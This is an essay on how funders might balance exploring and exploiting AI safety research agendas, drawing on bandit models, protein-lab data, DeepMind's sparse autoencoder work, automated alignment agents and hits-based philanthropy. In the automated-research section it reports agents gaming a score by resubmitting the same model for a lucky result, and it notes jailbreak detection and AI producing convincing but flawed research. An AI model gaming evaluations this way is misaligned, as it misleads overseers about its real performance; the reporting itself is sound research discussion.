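If β is 0.9, B's index is 21.4, far above A's 10, so the funder should try B. If β is 0.5, which means an average horizon of two years, B's index is exactly 10, the same as A's, and the funder can choose either.

Picking the highest index maximizes the expected total, but only under strict assumptions. The funder must start with probabilities, work on one option at a time, and discount the future at a constant rate. Results on one option must reveal nothing about the others, and options must not change while nobody works on them.

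Upper confidence bounds don't require any starting probabilities. The funder gives each option the benefit of the doubt, and less of it as evidence comes in. In the standard version, UCB1, the funder tries everything once and then scores each option by

average payoff so far + √(2 ln N / n),

where N is the number of trials so far, n is the number on this option, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Suppose that after 100 trials, A has had 90 with an average of 0.5, and B has had 10 with an average of 0.3. A scores 0.5 + 0.32 = 0.82 and B scores 0.3 + 0.96 = 1.26, so the funder tries B again. If B had the same average after 30 of the 100 trials, A would win by 0.86 to 0.85.

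If an option's payoffs keep following the same distribution and each result arrives before the next choice, UCB1's total loss from not always choosing the best option grows only with the logarithm of the number of trials. This slow growth is reassuring when a funder can run thousands of trials, but not when it can run only five.

Under Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, the funder draws one possible payoff for each option at random from current beliefs, picks the option with the highest draw, and updates the beliefs after seeing the result. The probability of picking an option therefore equals the funder's probability that it is the best. B has a 20 percent chance of being better than A, so the funder would try it with a probability of 20 percent each year, and on average would first do so in the fifth year. That is a serious delay when only ten years are available.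 Thompson sampling also needs starting probabilities and enough rounds for bad draws to matter little.

### How well AI safety fits the models

All three rules assume that the funder can observe payoffs. A safety funder mostly sees proxies, such as benchmark scores, papers and expert opinions. Suppose a year on B always makes a good agenda look good, but also makes a worthless one look good a quarter of the time, and the funder never finds out. The funder then has a 20 percent chance (0.8 × 0.25) of wrongly leaving A, which loses 10 a year. The net gain from the trial falls from 4 to 2 for each later year. If half of all worthless agendas look good, the gain is zero, and the trial is not worthwhile over any horizon.

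A funder may also have very few rounds. If each trial takes a year, it could run only about six in a row before 2033, the summit participants' median forecast for AGI. There are dozens of agendas to try, so trying each one once, as UCB1 requires, would use up all the time. A large funder can run many trials at once, but then it can't use the result of one to choose the next.

Exploration is worth less as a deadline approaches. A funder with five years left gains 12 by trying B immediately, 4 by trying it in the third year and nothing by trying it in the fourth. Exploration can still be worthwhile when the deadline is uncertain. If one year and five years are equally likely to remain, an immediate trial gains 4 on average.

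Agendas also change in value as AI systems change. If a new kind of system made the result on B useless after one more year, the trial would only break even, no matter how distant the deadline was. Unlike slot machines, research methods also improve as people work on them, so a poor first year may mean that an agenda is bad or that it needs a second year.

Finally, the best agenda may be one that nobody has thought of yet. The standard models start with a fixed list of options, so a funder can't use them to decide how much to spend on finding new ones.

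### When only the final choice counts

Bandit models usually add up the payoffs from every round. But if an AI company will have to pick one safety method for its first dangerous system, and nothing the methods achieve before then matters much, the funder's aim is to find the best method in time. Statisticians call this best-arm identification. A year on B then uses the researchers' time but no longer loses the funder 4, because the 10 that A would have yielded that year has no value.

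In an ordinary bandit problem, a funder gradually moves nearly all trials to the leading option. When only the final choice counts, the leader's close rivals deserve more trials, because the funder is most likely to choose wrongly among options that are nearly equal. A simple procedure is to halve the list repeatedly. With eight agendas and 24 researcher-years, the funder could give each agenda one researcher-year and drop the worst four. The remaining four would get two each, and the best two of those would then get four each. Each finalist ends with seven researcher-years, compared with three under an equal split.

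AI safety falls between the two models. Some research protects systems that people already use, so its payoffs count along the way. The funder must also leave time to develop the method it chooses. If dangerous systems are six years away and engineers need three years to build a method into them, the funder has only three years to choose.

### Evidence from structural biology labs

Zhuo's *Navigating the Exploitation-Exploration Tradeoff* is the most detailed test of bandit models on real research. It uses data from the Protein Structure Initiative, a $1.3 billion US programme that ran from 2000 to 2015 to determine the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Its laboratories ran nearly a million trials on more than 300,000 proteins, and 98 percent of the trials failed. Each protein was like a slot machine with a single prize, because finding the same structure again had little value.

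Zhuo studied the four largest labs from 2005 onwards. Zhuo first reconstructed what each lab would have believed on each day about its chances with each protein, using only earlier trials, and then looked for the decision rule that best explained which trials the labs ran. The labs hadn't followed a formal algorithm, but all four behaved much as if they had, and the best fit for each was an upper-confidence-bound rule with an extra penalty for proteins that the lab hadn't tried for a long time.

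Zhuo then simulated how other rules would have performed. At the Joint Center for Structural Genomics in California, trying every new protein once and then always choosing the best-looking trial would have raised the total reward by 28 percent. At the other three labs, none of the alternatives beat the rule the lab already seemed to follow.

Always choosing the best-looking trial, with no deliberate exploration, would have raised the Californian lab's reward by about 25 percent, so the 28 percent is not evidence that the lab explored too little. The same policy would have cut the reward by 71 percent at the Illinois lab and 65 percent at the New Jersey lab. The fourth lab, in New York, had unreliable data. An earlier draft, *Exploit or Explore?* (Zhuo, 2022), estimated that the labs would have produced 51 percent less without exploration, but this overall figure does not show the differences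 between them.

With only four labs, Zhuo can't explain why they differ. The simulations also depend on an estimated model of each trial's true chance of success, and they measure rewards by what each lab seemed to value.

Better information would have helped the labs more than a better rule for choosing trials. If they had known every protein's true chance of success, their rewards could have nearly doubled. With perfect knowledge, they would have done best by choosing the most promising trials, but that policy was sensitive to errors in judgment. When Zhuo added a large random error to the Illinois lab's judgments, the lab's reward fell by 61 percent under that policy, compared with 5 percent under the upper-confidence-bound rule.

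This supports exploration when a funder's rankings are poor, as they probably are in AI safety. But the labs ran 23 to 65 trials a day and could see whether each produced a structure, while a safety funder has no comparable record to learn from.

### Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a network's activity into recognisable pieces. The team mainly measured how accurately a small number of pieces could reproduce the original activity, but nobody knew how accurate the reconstruction had to be for the tool to be useful.

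In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore tested sparse autoencoders on the practical task of detecting harmful intent in users' requests. They compared the autoencoders with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on the network's activity. The test included jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards) that were absent from the training examples. They had expected a classifier built from a few recognisable pieces to cope better with unfamiliar requests.

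The linear probes were nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar requests. Classifiers that used about 20 pieces handled familiar requests well but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, and those that used a single piece couldn't fit the training examples. Adapting the autoencoders to chat data closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues didn't think this result alone justified a change of direction, but other groups were also reporting disappointing results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods did about as well even on tasks where the autoencoders had first looked promising, such as spotting poor-quality data. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if autoencoders were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they do better than other methods. They gave the work lower priority and said they might return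 to it if someone made progress on its main problems.

Later evidence suggests that the original measure of progress was misleading. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports a test on artificial data with known features. Three of four leading designs found only 7 to 9 percent of these features, although they reproduced about 71 percent of the variation in the data.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a broader change of strategy in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. It gave up complete reverse-engineering of networks as its main goal and turned to tasks with a clearer link to safety. When exploring a new direction, the team now aims to get a good signal within two weeks and to drop the direction if it shows no sign of working. Researchers who want to continue should extend the work only once, for another fixed period. The post calls the problem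 "fundamentally a question of explore-exploit" and says that many researchers persist too long with unproductive ideas.

One of several objections to the change is that the team tested the wrong use of the tool. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that sparse autoencoders may be poor at detecting concepts researchers already know about but are especially good at discovering unknown ones. Smith and colleagues saw some of this themselves when the autoencoders helped them notice accidental differences between their harmful and harmless examples. A negative result on one task is therefore weak evidence about other uses, and Google DeepMind still recommends the tool for discovery.

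Richard, a commenter on the new strategy, objected that researchers can almost never explain in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and gave Newton and Darwin as examples. The team had addressed a similar objection in the post. It accepted that undirected work might produce the most important insights and that some of the field should do it, but expected that too many researchers would choose it because they enjoy it.

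The post also describes a project that a strict two-week limit might have ended too early. Researchers working with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic spent a month or two asking what a chatbot's "assistant" character is, without a precise goal. They found a pattern of network activity linked to that character, which led to measurable questions such as whether strengthening the pattern makes the model harder to jailbreak. The team thinks the project might have made no progress if the researchers had insisted on a measurable task from the start.

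A third objection comes from *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a post by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team writing in a personal capacity. It argues that researchers who fully understand why a safety method works can better predict whether it will work on future systems. It also argues that work towards full understanding provides useful feedback of its own. In 2022 researchers needed more than two dozen large network components to explain one simple behaviour. The OpenAI team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen much smaller ones, though only in models that it trained specially to be easy to understand.

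Part of this disagreement is about how long to wait for results. One commenter on the OpenAI researcher's post thought a "promising" agenda should mean one that could produce useful results with ten years of effort, perhaps plus a lot of AI labour. Someone who expects dangerous systems in three years can't wait that long and should give more weight to early results. Google DeepMind's team wants its work to be useful within about ten years and particularly values work that becomes useful within two to five.

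The team seems to have been right to replace its measure of progress, whichever side is right about interpretability. It wrote that it had learned little in the first six months of work on sparse autoencoders about whether they would achieve their purpose. It could have learned much more from a practical test during those months, and the test would have been worth running even if the autoencoders had passed.

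### Cheaper trials through automated research

AI systems can now run some of these trials themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). Five agents worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods and tested each method with about 30 minutes of training on a single chip.

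The best methods reduced all ten failures, and the improvements carried over to larger models and to tests the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues also collected ideas for seven of the failures from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model usage fees, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

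The comparison favours the agents, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it probably included some luck. Some agents resubmitted the same model in the hope of getting a better score by chance, which accounted for 26 of the 39 methods that Chen and colleagues flagged for cheating.

Still, trials that took so little time and so few resources would change the earlier calculation. If the funder could find out whether B works in a month instead of a year, it would give up a third of a unit instead of 4, and the trial would be worth running over any horizon longer than two months. The funder could then test many agendas that wouldn't justify a year of a researcher's time.

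But making trials easy to run doesn't guarantee broad exploration. For sycophancy, 98 percent of the agents' methods used the same basic approach. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that an AI judge considered novel, the winning method did much better than the usual approach in a broader audit of power-seeking, but worse in the audit of sycophancy.

Automation helps most where researchers can measure the failure, because the agents need a score to optimize. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that on tasks where people can't reliably judge the work, AI systems could produce convincing research with serious errors that nobody notices. In the earlier example, a test that makes half of all worthless agendas look good has no value as information, even if it is free.

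Some failures are also slow to appear. Chen and colleagues point out that harder failures may show up only after an AI system has worked on a task for days, and that researchers may need many such runs to see them reliably. They worry that progress on alignment could therefore fall behind progress on capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. They suggest training AI systems to predict which experiments will work, so that researchers can save the long runs for the most promising ideas.

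A funder who follows visible progress will probably move money towards agendas that AI agents can test, since these will produce results fastest. But if agents can do most of that work for a few dollars an hour, an experienced researcher may add more by working on an agenda that still lacks a good test, or by designing one.

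## Why researchers left to themselves may explore too little

A field may explore too little even if each researcher chooses their own projects sensibly. A researcher who tries an unpromising idea loses a year and perhaps some career prospects, while everyone else can use the result. By contrast, a single funder who tries a new agenda both pays for the trial and can use what it learns.

### When everyone picks the better method

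Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined a community of chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs, or guess and build models out of toy parts. Everyone agrees that a chemist is more likely to succeed with X-rays, so they all use X-rays. They never find the structure, because only model-building would have worked.

In one version of Kitcher's model, n people on a method give it a chance of success of

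p × (1 − e^(−kn)),

where p is the method's chance with unlimited staff and k is how quickly it responds to extra people. Kitcher assumes that at most one of the methods can succeed. With N people in all, the best number to put on the better method is

(kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k.

Suppose there are 100 chemists, k is 0.05, and p is 0.6 for X-rays and 0.3 for models.

| How the chemists choose | X-rays | Models | Chance of success |
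|---|---|---|---|
| Each picks the likelier method | 100 | 0 | 60% |
| Each tries to win a prize | 72 | 28 | 81% |
| A planner assigns them | 57 | 43 | 83% |

The planner would split them up only if there were enough of them. With fewer than 15 chemists, all should use X-rays.

Kitcher's historical example is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could be strong enough to move the continents. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept working on the theory anyway. Kitcher thinks geology was better off because they did, even if du Toit's own choice was unreasonable on the evidence of the time.

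### Credit for being first

The middle row of the table describes chemists who care only about a prize for finding the structure. If a method succeeds, everyone using it is equally likely to win, so a crowded method offers each person a small chance. Some therefore switch to models, although they think models are less likely to work.

Slightly too many prize-seekers still choose X-rays. At the planner's split, an X-ray chemist has about a 1 percent chance of winning the prize and a model-builder about 0.6 percent, so model-builders have a reason to switch to X-rays. But a model-builder who switches mostly reduces the chances of the chemists already there.

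Michael Strevens argued in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) that science already has a prize like this. Its "priority rule" gives all the credit for a discovery to the first person to make it, however close others were. Strevens explained the rule as a way of dividing researchers among programmes so that society benefits as much as possible. He also considered paying researchers according to how much each one raises their project's chance of success. In the example, that scheme would produce exactly the planner's split.

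AI safety researchers who ask where they would add most are in effect following the second scheme, although it doesn't pay them. They could divide the work better than prize-seekers do, but they need to know what everyone else is doing. In *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) simulated 500 scientists choosing between an easy project and a harder one that needed more people. When all of them could see one another's choices, most worked on the harder project, which was the right choice for a field of that size. When each could see only the nearest eighth or so of the community, nobody did. A scientist who sees 60 colleagues behaves as if the field had 60 people, and a field that small should do the easy project. Public headcounts and lists of agendas, such as Arb Research's review, are therefore useful even when rough.

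Credit may also spread researchers across methods less than Strevens's argument requires. Kellogg Insight (2025) describes a study by Hill and Stein of more than 1,600 races to publish protein structures. Papers that came second received 21 percent fewer citations over five years and were only 2.6 percent less likely to be published. If runners-up keep most of the credit, a crowded method deters researchers less. In the extreme case, where everyone who used the winning method got full credit, all 100 chemists would go back to X-rays. In *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), Strevens later examined several ways the rule can fail. He uses "herding" to mean that one programme ends up with far more researchers than is best.

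### Waiting for someone else to run the trial

Kitcher's chemists know the odds from the start. When researchers have to discover the odds by experiment, they have another reason to hold back.

In the earlier example of a reliable agenda A and an uncertain agenda B, a funder with ten years left could expect to lose 4 units during a year's trial of B, but to come out 32 ahead overall. Now suppose ten organisations face this choice and publish their results. An organisation gains 36 if another runs the trial, because it avoids the loss of 4. If nobody else does and it runs the trial itself a year later, it gains only 28. So each organisation should wait if it thinks there is more than a 50 percent chance that another will run the trial in the first year.

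If all ten organisations are equally inclined to wait, waiting and testing end up equally attractive to each of them. Each then runs the trial with a probability of about 7 percent, which leaves a 46 percent chance that nobody runs it in the first year. With only two organisations, that chance would be 25 percent. Adding organisations makes it more likely that nobody runs the trial, even though the information becomes more valuable to the group.

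Bolton and Harris (1999), in *Strategic Experimentation*, first extended the standard two-option bandit problem to many players who learn from one another's trials. Since anyone can use the information, players are tempted to leave the trials to others. But Bolton and Harris also found that a player has an extra reason to run a trial today if it will lead others to run more trials sooner.

Keller, Rady and Cripps (2004), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, studied a case in which players learn that an option is good when it pays out at some random time. They proved that players experiment too little in every equilibrium where their choices depend only on their current beliefs about the option. But Hörner (2019), in *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games*, shows that for a broad class of these games, efficient equilibria exist if players can also respond to one another's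 past behaviour, for instance by cutting back their own trials after someone else has shirked.

Free-riding is probably a smaller problem in AI safety than among competing companies. Many safety researchers want catastrophe averted, no matter who does it, so they count the benefit to others as a reason to run a trial. But they still need jobs, and a year spent showing that an idea doesn't work may leave a junior researcher with little to show an employer. A funder can remove much of this career risk by paying for the trial and promising further support whatever the result.

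### When shared results mislead everyone

Even researchers who are willing to experiment may stop too early because they all see the same discouraging results. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* gives an example with four medical researchers and a new treatment that is better than the old one. They put the probability that it is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. The two above 0.5 test it, and both happen to get results that count slightly against it. After all four see these results, their probabilities fall to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. They all then use the old treatment, which gives them no evidence about the new one, so they never learn that it is better.

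If the most optimistic researcher had seen only their own result, they would still have put the probability at about 0.56 and run another test. Zollman simulated larger groups and found the same pattern. When researchers saw only their neighbours' results, they learned more slowly but were more likely to settle on the better option, because a run of bad luck discouraged a few people instead of everyone.

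*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran Zollman's simulations with a wider range of settings. Zollman had given the old option a success rate of 50 percent and the new one 50.1 percent. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials a round, the benefit of sharing less fell below two percentage points when the new option succeeded 51 percent of the time, and it vanished at 52.5 percent. The benefit also shrank in larger groups. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, groups that shared everything found the better option 99.1 percent of the time and took about 20 rounds. Groups that shared only with neighbours always found it, but took nearly 2,000 rounds.

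A small safety agenda may well meet the conditions for Zollman's effect, since it has few researchers, little data and rival approaches that are hard to tell apart. But keeping results private would be a poor remedy for a field that may have only a few years. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest instead that some researchers keep testing an option that looks slightly worse, and that the community demand more data before giving up on any option.

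Sparse autoencoders are a recent case where this advice applies. If every researcher had stopped working on them after the disappointing results of 2025, nobody would have been left to produce evidence that could correct the decision if it was a mistake, so the field is safer if a few people continue.

### Searching a landscape of projects

The models so far offer a choice between two options, but a simulation that Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon published in 2009 has thousands. They represented a research topic as a hilly landscape in which each point is a possible approach, nearby points are similar approaches, and height is scientific significance. "Followers" moved towards approaches that others had tried with success, while "mavericks" avoided them. Mavericks did much better, and adding a few of them to a population of followers helped the followers too.

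In 2015, Jason Alexander, Johannes Himmelreich and Christopher Thompson re-examined Weisberg and Muldoon's model and identified errors that had led to its conclusions. They argued that seeking novel approaches isn't always the best strategy, and that Weisberg and Muldoon hadn't shown that a mixed community does better. Johanna Thoma objected that scientists in the model could move only to neighbouring approaches. When she let them jump further, dividing the labour did help, provided they knew enough about work unlike their own.

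The result therefore depends on details that nobody has measured. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* notes that philosophers' simulations of this sort are abstract and highly idealised, while sociologists have tended to check theirs against empirical studies.

### Peer review and lotteries

In practice, scientists can explore only what someone will fund. Avin's *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* added a funding body to the landscape model. Scientists received grants of two to seven years. Completing a project added its significance to a running total and left that project with none. In the fuller version of the model, a major discovery also made similar projects less valuable and created a new hill of significant projects elsewhere in the landscape.

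Avin compared several ways of choosing whom to fund over 50 simulated years. "Peer review" funded the most significant proposals among those close to past or present projects, the only ones reviewers could judge. A lottery funded proposals at random. A mixed scheme, which Avin calls triage, gave half the grants to the best proposals that reviewers could judge and half at random to proposals they couldn't.

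With 10,000 or more possible projects, the lottery produced a higher total than peer review. Reviewers kept choosing familiar kinds of projects, whose value earlier work had partly used up. The lottery lost its advantage as reviewers became able to judge less familiar proposals, but triage stayed ahead of peer review for longer.

Some of the model's assumptions favour lotteries. Its scientists are all equally able and gain nothing from experience, and no project does any harm. In AI safety, some proposals would mainly make AI systems more capable, so a funder would need to screen proposals before drawing lots. The model also has 200 possible projects for each scientist, which leaves a great many unexplored.

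Sorzano and Pueche-Granados (2026), in *Research Funding as a Decision Problem Under Heavy-Tailed Uncertainty*, used real data and reached nearly the opposite result. They ranked about 4,400 researchers at 20 institutions by publications and citations in two successive five-year periods. They then looked for a way to allocate money, based on scores from the first period, that would give the most to people who did well in the second. The best lottery they found funded only five people.

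They attribute this to heavy-tailed results, where a few researchers have most of the impact. But they assume in their measure that doubling a researcher's money doubles the value it produces. If returns are linear in this way, all the money should go to the best option, whether or not results are heavy-tailed. The percentile ranks they used also have no heavy tail. Aagaard and colleagues' review of real grants mostly found diminishing returns.

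Sorzano and Pueche-Granados add exploration as a separate goal instead of recommending funding for five people. They penalise any departure from equal chances, which produces a biased lottery in which researchers with better past performance are more likely to be drawn. The strength of the penalty is a policy choice. Under one setting, a researcher with a score of 0.9 is 7.4 times as likely to be drawn as one with 0.5. Under a weaker preference for past success, that researcher is only 1.5 times as likely to be drawn.

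The two studies reach different conclusions about exploration largely because they maximise different things. Avin adds up discoveries over 50 years, so a project on unexplored ground can raise the total by showing reviewers what lies nearby. Sorzano and Pueche-Granados score a single allocation by the next five years' results. Since there is no later decision for new knowledge to improve, exploration can only lower the score. Avin's measure is closer to what a safety funder wants, though few safety funders expect to have 50 years.

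### Reinforcement learning: herding or hindsight?

Woodside and Hendrycks criticize what sounds like herding in early AI safety research. By their account, a few of the first safety researchers thought reinforcement learning was the most promising route to very capable AI. These researchers encouraged others to work on it, because any problem in ordinary deep learning can also be written as a reinforcement learning problem. Meanwhile, the much larger machine learning community was focusing more on deep learning without reinforcement learning. Woodside and Hendrycks think safety researchers could easily have avoided the mistake by diversifying.

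The fact that deep learning turned out to matter more doesn't prove Woodside and Hendrycks right. Suppose researchers at the time had good reason to think reinforcement learning was 70 percent likely to be the more important area. With logarithmic returns, the best split of researchers would then have been 70/30, whichever area later proved more important. A 95/5 split would have been herding even if reinforcement learning had mattered more. Judging whether the field herded requires knowing how many people worked on each area and what they could reasonably have believed, and Woodside and Hendrycks give no figures for either.

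The concentration may also have done less damage than they suggest. The field was tiny, and a community below a certain size should work on one thing. Some of the work also carried over. In one reinforcement learning experiment, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from human feedback, and companies later used the same basic method to train language models. They now use a great deal of reinforcement learning to train those models to act as agents, which has made early research on how systems game their rewards more relevant again.

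Still, the reason people gave for choosing reinforcement learning was weak. Researchers won't necessarily make more progress in a framework because it is more general, and Woodside and Hendrycks point out that the extra problems in reinforcement learning were much harder to work on. If many people chose the area for its generality, their agreement was poor evidence that they chose well. Some herding seems likely, but nobody has shown how much there was.

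### Is the field now too scattered?

The opposite complaint, that researchers spread their effort too thinly, is at least as plausible today. If half of the field's roughly 600 technical researchers worked on the few most popular agendas and the rest were spread over 40 others, each of the smaller agendas would have seven or eight people. The field would be testing many ideas but, outside the few crowded agendas, would lack the staff to follow up the good ones.

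Several of the pressures described above encourage researchers to start something new, including the desire for credit for being first and a tendency to trust their own views over their colleagues'. Founding an agenda may also bring more recognition than being the tenth person on someone else's, even when joining would do more good.

In a second version of Kitcher's model, a method needs a critical mass of people, say 40, to reach its full chance of success. Suppose again that 100 chemists all use X-rays. A chemist who leaves alone to build models cuts their chance of the prize from 0.6 percent to about 0.06 percent, so nobody leaves. But if 20 leave together, each has a chance of 0.75 percent. None of them would do better by going back, and others have a reason to join. Kitcher concludes that it can help to have laboratory directors who can take their whole staff with them when they change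 direction.

A safety funder could do something similar by recruiting a team for a neglected agenda once a small trial has gone well, instead of supporting lone researchers on many agendas. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, stresses that moving scientists from one method to another is difficult, which makes training and recruitment important. Rather than take people away from other work, the funder could recruit newcomers now finishing AI safety fellowships, most of whom have not yet spent years on any one agenda.

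## Hits-based giving and heavy-tailed results

A funder who backs a neglected agenda has to accept that it will probably fail. In a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Holden Karnofsky argued that much of the best philanthropy involves funding many projects that will probably fail, because a few very large successes should make up for the rest. He called this approach hits-based giving. The foundation would even support work with a more than 90 percent chance of failure if the expected value was high enough.

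### The argument and the habits that follow

Karnofsky compares two grants of $1 million. One is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths. The other has a 90 percent chance of achieving nothing and a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000. Their expected values are equal, so he has no preference between them.

He had other reasons to think the best grants would often be risky. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for crop research that led to the Green Revolution, which many people credit with saving over a billion lives. Katharine McCormick paid for crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. One success on this scale could make up for many failures. Foundations also don't have to make a profit or win votes, so they can support ideas that investors and governments won't. Venture capitalists, who face a similar choice between uncertain projects, make most of their money from a few investments.

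A hits-based funder doesn't require strong evidence. Such evidence is expensive to collect, so an idea that already has it probably has other funders too. The funder listens to experts but is willing to side with a minority of them, although Karnofsky would worry if no experienced person agreed. The funder also looks for strong leaders and gives them money with few conditions.

It also keeps the number of decision-makers small. In a 2017 talk, published by GiveWell (2018), Karnofsky described a "50/40/10 rule" for the foundation's programme staff. He and Cari Tuna, who approved the grants, wanted half of the money to go to grants they themselves could defend. Another 40 percent could go to grants that might make sense to someone who knew the area better. Staff could spend the last 10 percent almost as they liked.

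Requiring reviewers to agree can filter out proposals that would become hits. Suppose five reviewers each have a 40 percent chance of liking such a proposal, and they judge independently. The proposal has a 1 percent chance of being funded if all five must like it, and a 92 percent chance if one enthusiast is enough. Good Science Project's *High-Risk, High-Reward Research* recommends that public agencies try the second rule by giving each reviewer a "golden ticket" to fund a proposal that the others dislike.

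Golden tickets also let in bad proposals. If each of five reviewers independently has a 20 percent chance of liking a worthless proposal, at least one will support it 67 percent of the time. A funder who uses golden tickets to catch nearly every hit must also fund many failures.

### How heavy tails change the arithmetic

Results are heavy-tailed when extreme values are common enough that a few of them make up much of the total. If the value of research projects followed a bell curve with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, the best tenth of projects would produce about 14 percent of all the value. Under a Pareto distribution, the best fraction p of projects produces a share of

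p^(1 − 1/α).

If the value of projects follows a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5, the best tenth of projects produces 46 percent of the value and the best hundredth produces 22 percent. A funder who turns down the best few projects therefore loses far more than one who funds a few useless ones.

A risky grant with a 10 percent chance of yielding 100 is worth 10 on average, while a safe one with a 90 percent chance of yielding 5 is worth 4.5.

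| Number of grants | Chance of at least one hit | Average total, risky grants | Average total, safe grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 41% | 50 | 22.5 |
| 20 | 88% | 200 | 90 |

A funder who makes five risky grants will usually end up with nothing, and so do worse than with five safe ones. But 20 risky grants do better than 20 safe ones about 85 percent of the time. These figures assume that the grants succeed or fail independently, whereas 20 agendas that share a false assumption would all fail.

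Making more grants doesn't raise their average value, so a funder who cares only about expected value needs a reason, such as diminishing returns, to make 20 grants instead of one large one.

The advantage of the risky grants also depends on a small probability that nobody can measure. If the chance of a hit is 4.5 percent, they are no better than the safe grants, and if it is 2 percent, they are less than half as good. Coefficient Giving's current version of the argument, *Hits-Based Giving*, is more cautious about this than the 2016 essay. It says the foundation's estimates are probably too optimistic more often than too pessimistic, which can be a practical reason to choose lower-risk grants. Picking the grant that looks best makes the problem worse, because the top-ranked option tends to be overestimated.

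### Many small grants, then a few large ones

Hits-based giving spreads money at the beginning and concentrates it later. Suppose a first grant of $1 million has a 10 percent chance of producing a hit worth 100, and the funder can soon tell whether it has. Each further million, up to $10 million, adds another 20 if the grant produced a hit and nothing if it failed.

A funder with $40 million could make 40 first grants, which would yield 400 on average. It could instead make 20 first grants and save the other $20 million for the projects that succeed. If two of the 20 succeed, which is the average, half of the money goes to a tenth of the projects and the total yield is 600.

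The MATS fellowship is a similar case. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the foundation gave $250,000 in 2019 to MATS, then a side project by some Stanford students. The first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff, and the foundation kept supporting the programme as it grew. Successful organisations can now use far more money. In November 2025 the foundation gave Redwood Research $36 million, 144 times its first grant to MATS.

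The foundation still makes many smaller bets. In 2025, its technical AI safety team gave $157 million, up from $46 million the year before, in more than 200 grants averaging less than $800,000. But its grantmakers have to split their time between starting new organisations and expanding old ones. Coefficient Giving thinks that helping to create an organisation takes much more work per dollar at first but can produce better results later.

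### Patience and the Howard Hughes investigators

A funder's patience may matter as much as the number of bets it makes, and the best evidence for this comes from biology. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American research charity, usually appoints scientists for five years and renews most of them at least once. It funds people rather than projects, so they can drop an idea that isn't working. The first review is lenient, and anyone who loses an appointment gets two more years of support. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) typically fund a specified project for three to five years and are less forgiving of failure at renewal.

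*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compares changes in the output of two groups: 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed between 1993 and 1995, and 393 winners of early-career prizes, who still had to rely on grants from bodies like the NIH. The study leaves out 49 people who had no good match in the other group, then gives more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the appointees.

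By their preferred estimate, an appointment raised a scientist's total number of papers by 39 percent, the number among the most-cited 5 percent of papers by 55 percent, and the number among the most-cited 1 percent by 97 percent. Appointees also published 35 percent more papers that did worse than anything they had written before, which is what we would expect if they were taking bigger risks. They moved into newer topics as well.

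The two groups had similar output for about three years after the appointments, and a gap appeared only after four or five. A funder who checked after three years would have concluded that the programme didn't work. The delay is awkward for AI safety because a five-year appointment starting in January 2027 might not produce extra hits until 2031 or 2032, just before the summit survey's median date for AGI.

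The institute didn't choose its scientists at random, so part of the difference may come from its skill at spotting people who were about to do something new. Azoulay and colleagues think the terms of the appointments explain most of it, partly because universities nominate the candidates, so adventurous scientists can't apply on their own. But the appointees also had generous budgets, and they published no more papers per dollar than NIH-funded researchers. A hits-based funder would want to know how many top papers each dollar produced, which the study doesn't report.

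The study also covers an elite, and the same terms might help ordinary researchers less. The institute gives a small number of proven people a lot of money and detailed feedback. Its results therefore support committing deeply to each bet, but they are little help in deciding how many bets to make. They also don't contradict the earlier finding that larger grants rarely produce better results, since the appointees got more freedom and time as well as more money.

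There is less evidence about programmes that pick risky projects. Azoulay and colleagues cite a finding that start-ups are more innovative when their investors tolerate failure. Good Science Project complains that the high-risk programmes at US science agencies are too small to matter, and that nobody has shown that they fund different projects from ordinary programmes. It wants high-risk programmes to require that most of their projects fail. That seems a poor target, because an agency could meet it by choosing bad projects.

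### The foundation's record

Coefficient Giving's best-known successes outside AI safety include early support for David Baker's work on designing proteins with machine learning, which helped Baker win a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Groups it funded also secured pledges from more than 2,700 companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Its research on using gene drives against malaria, by contrast, has advanced the science but hasn't yet saved lives. It also funded advocacy for pandemic preparedness after Covid-19, but most of the proposed government spending never came through.

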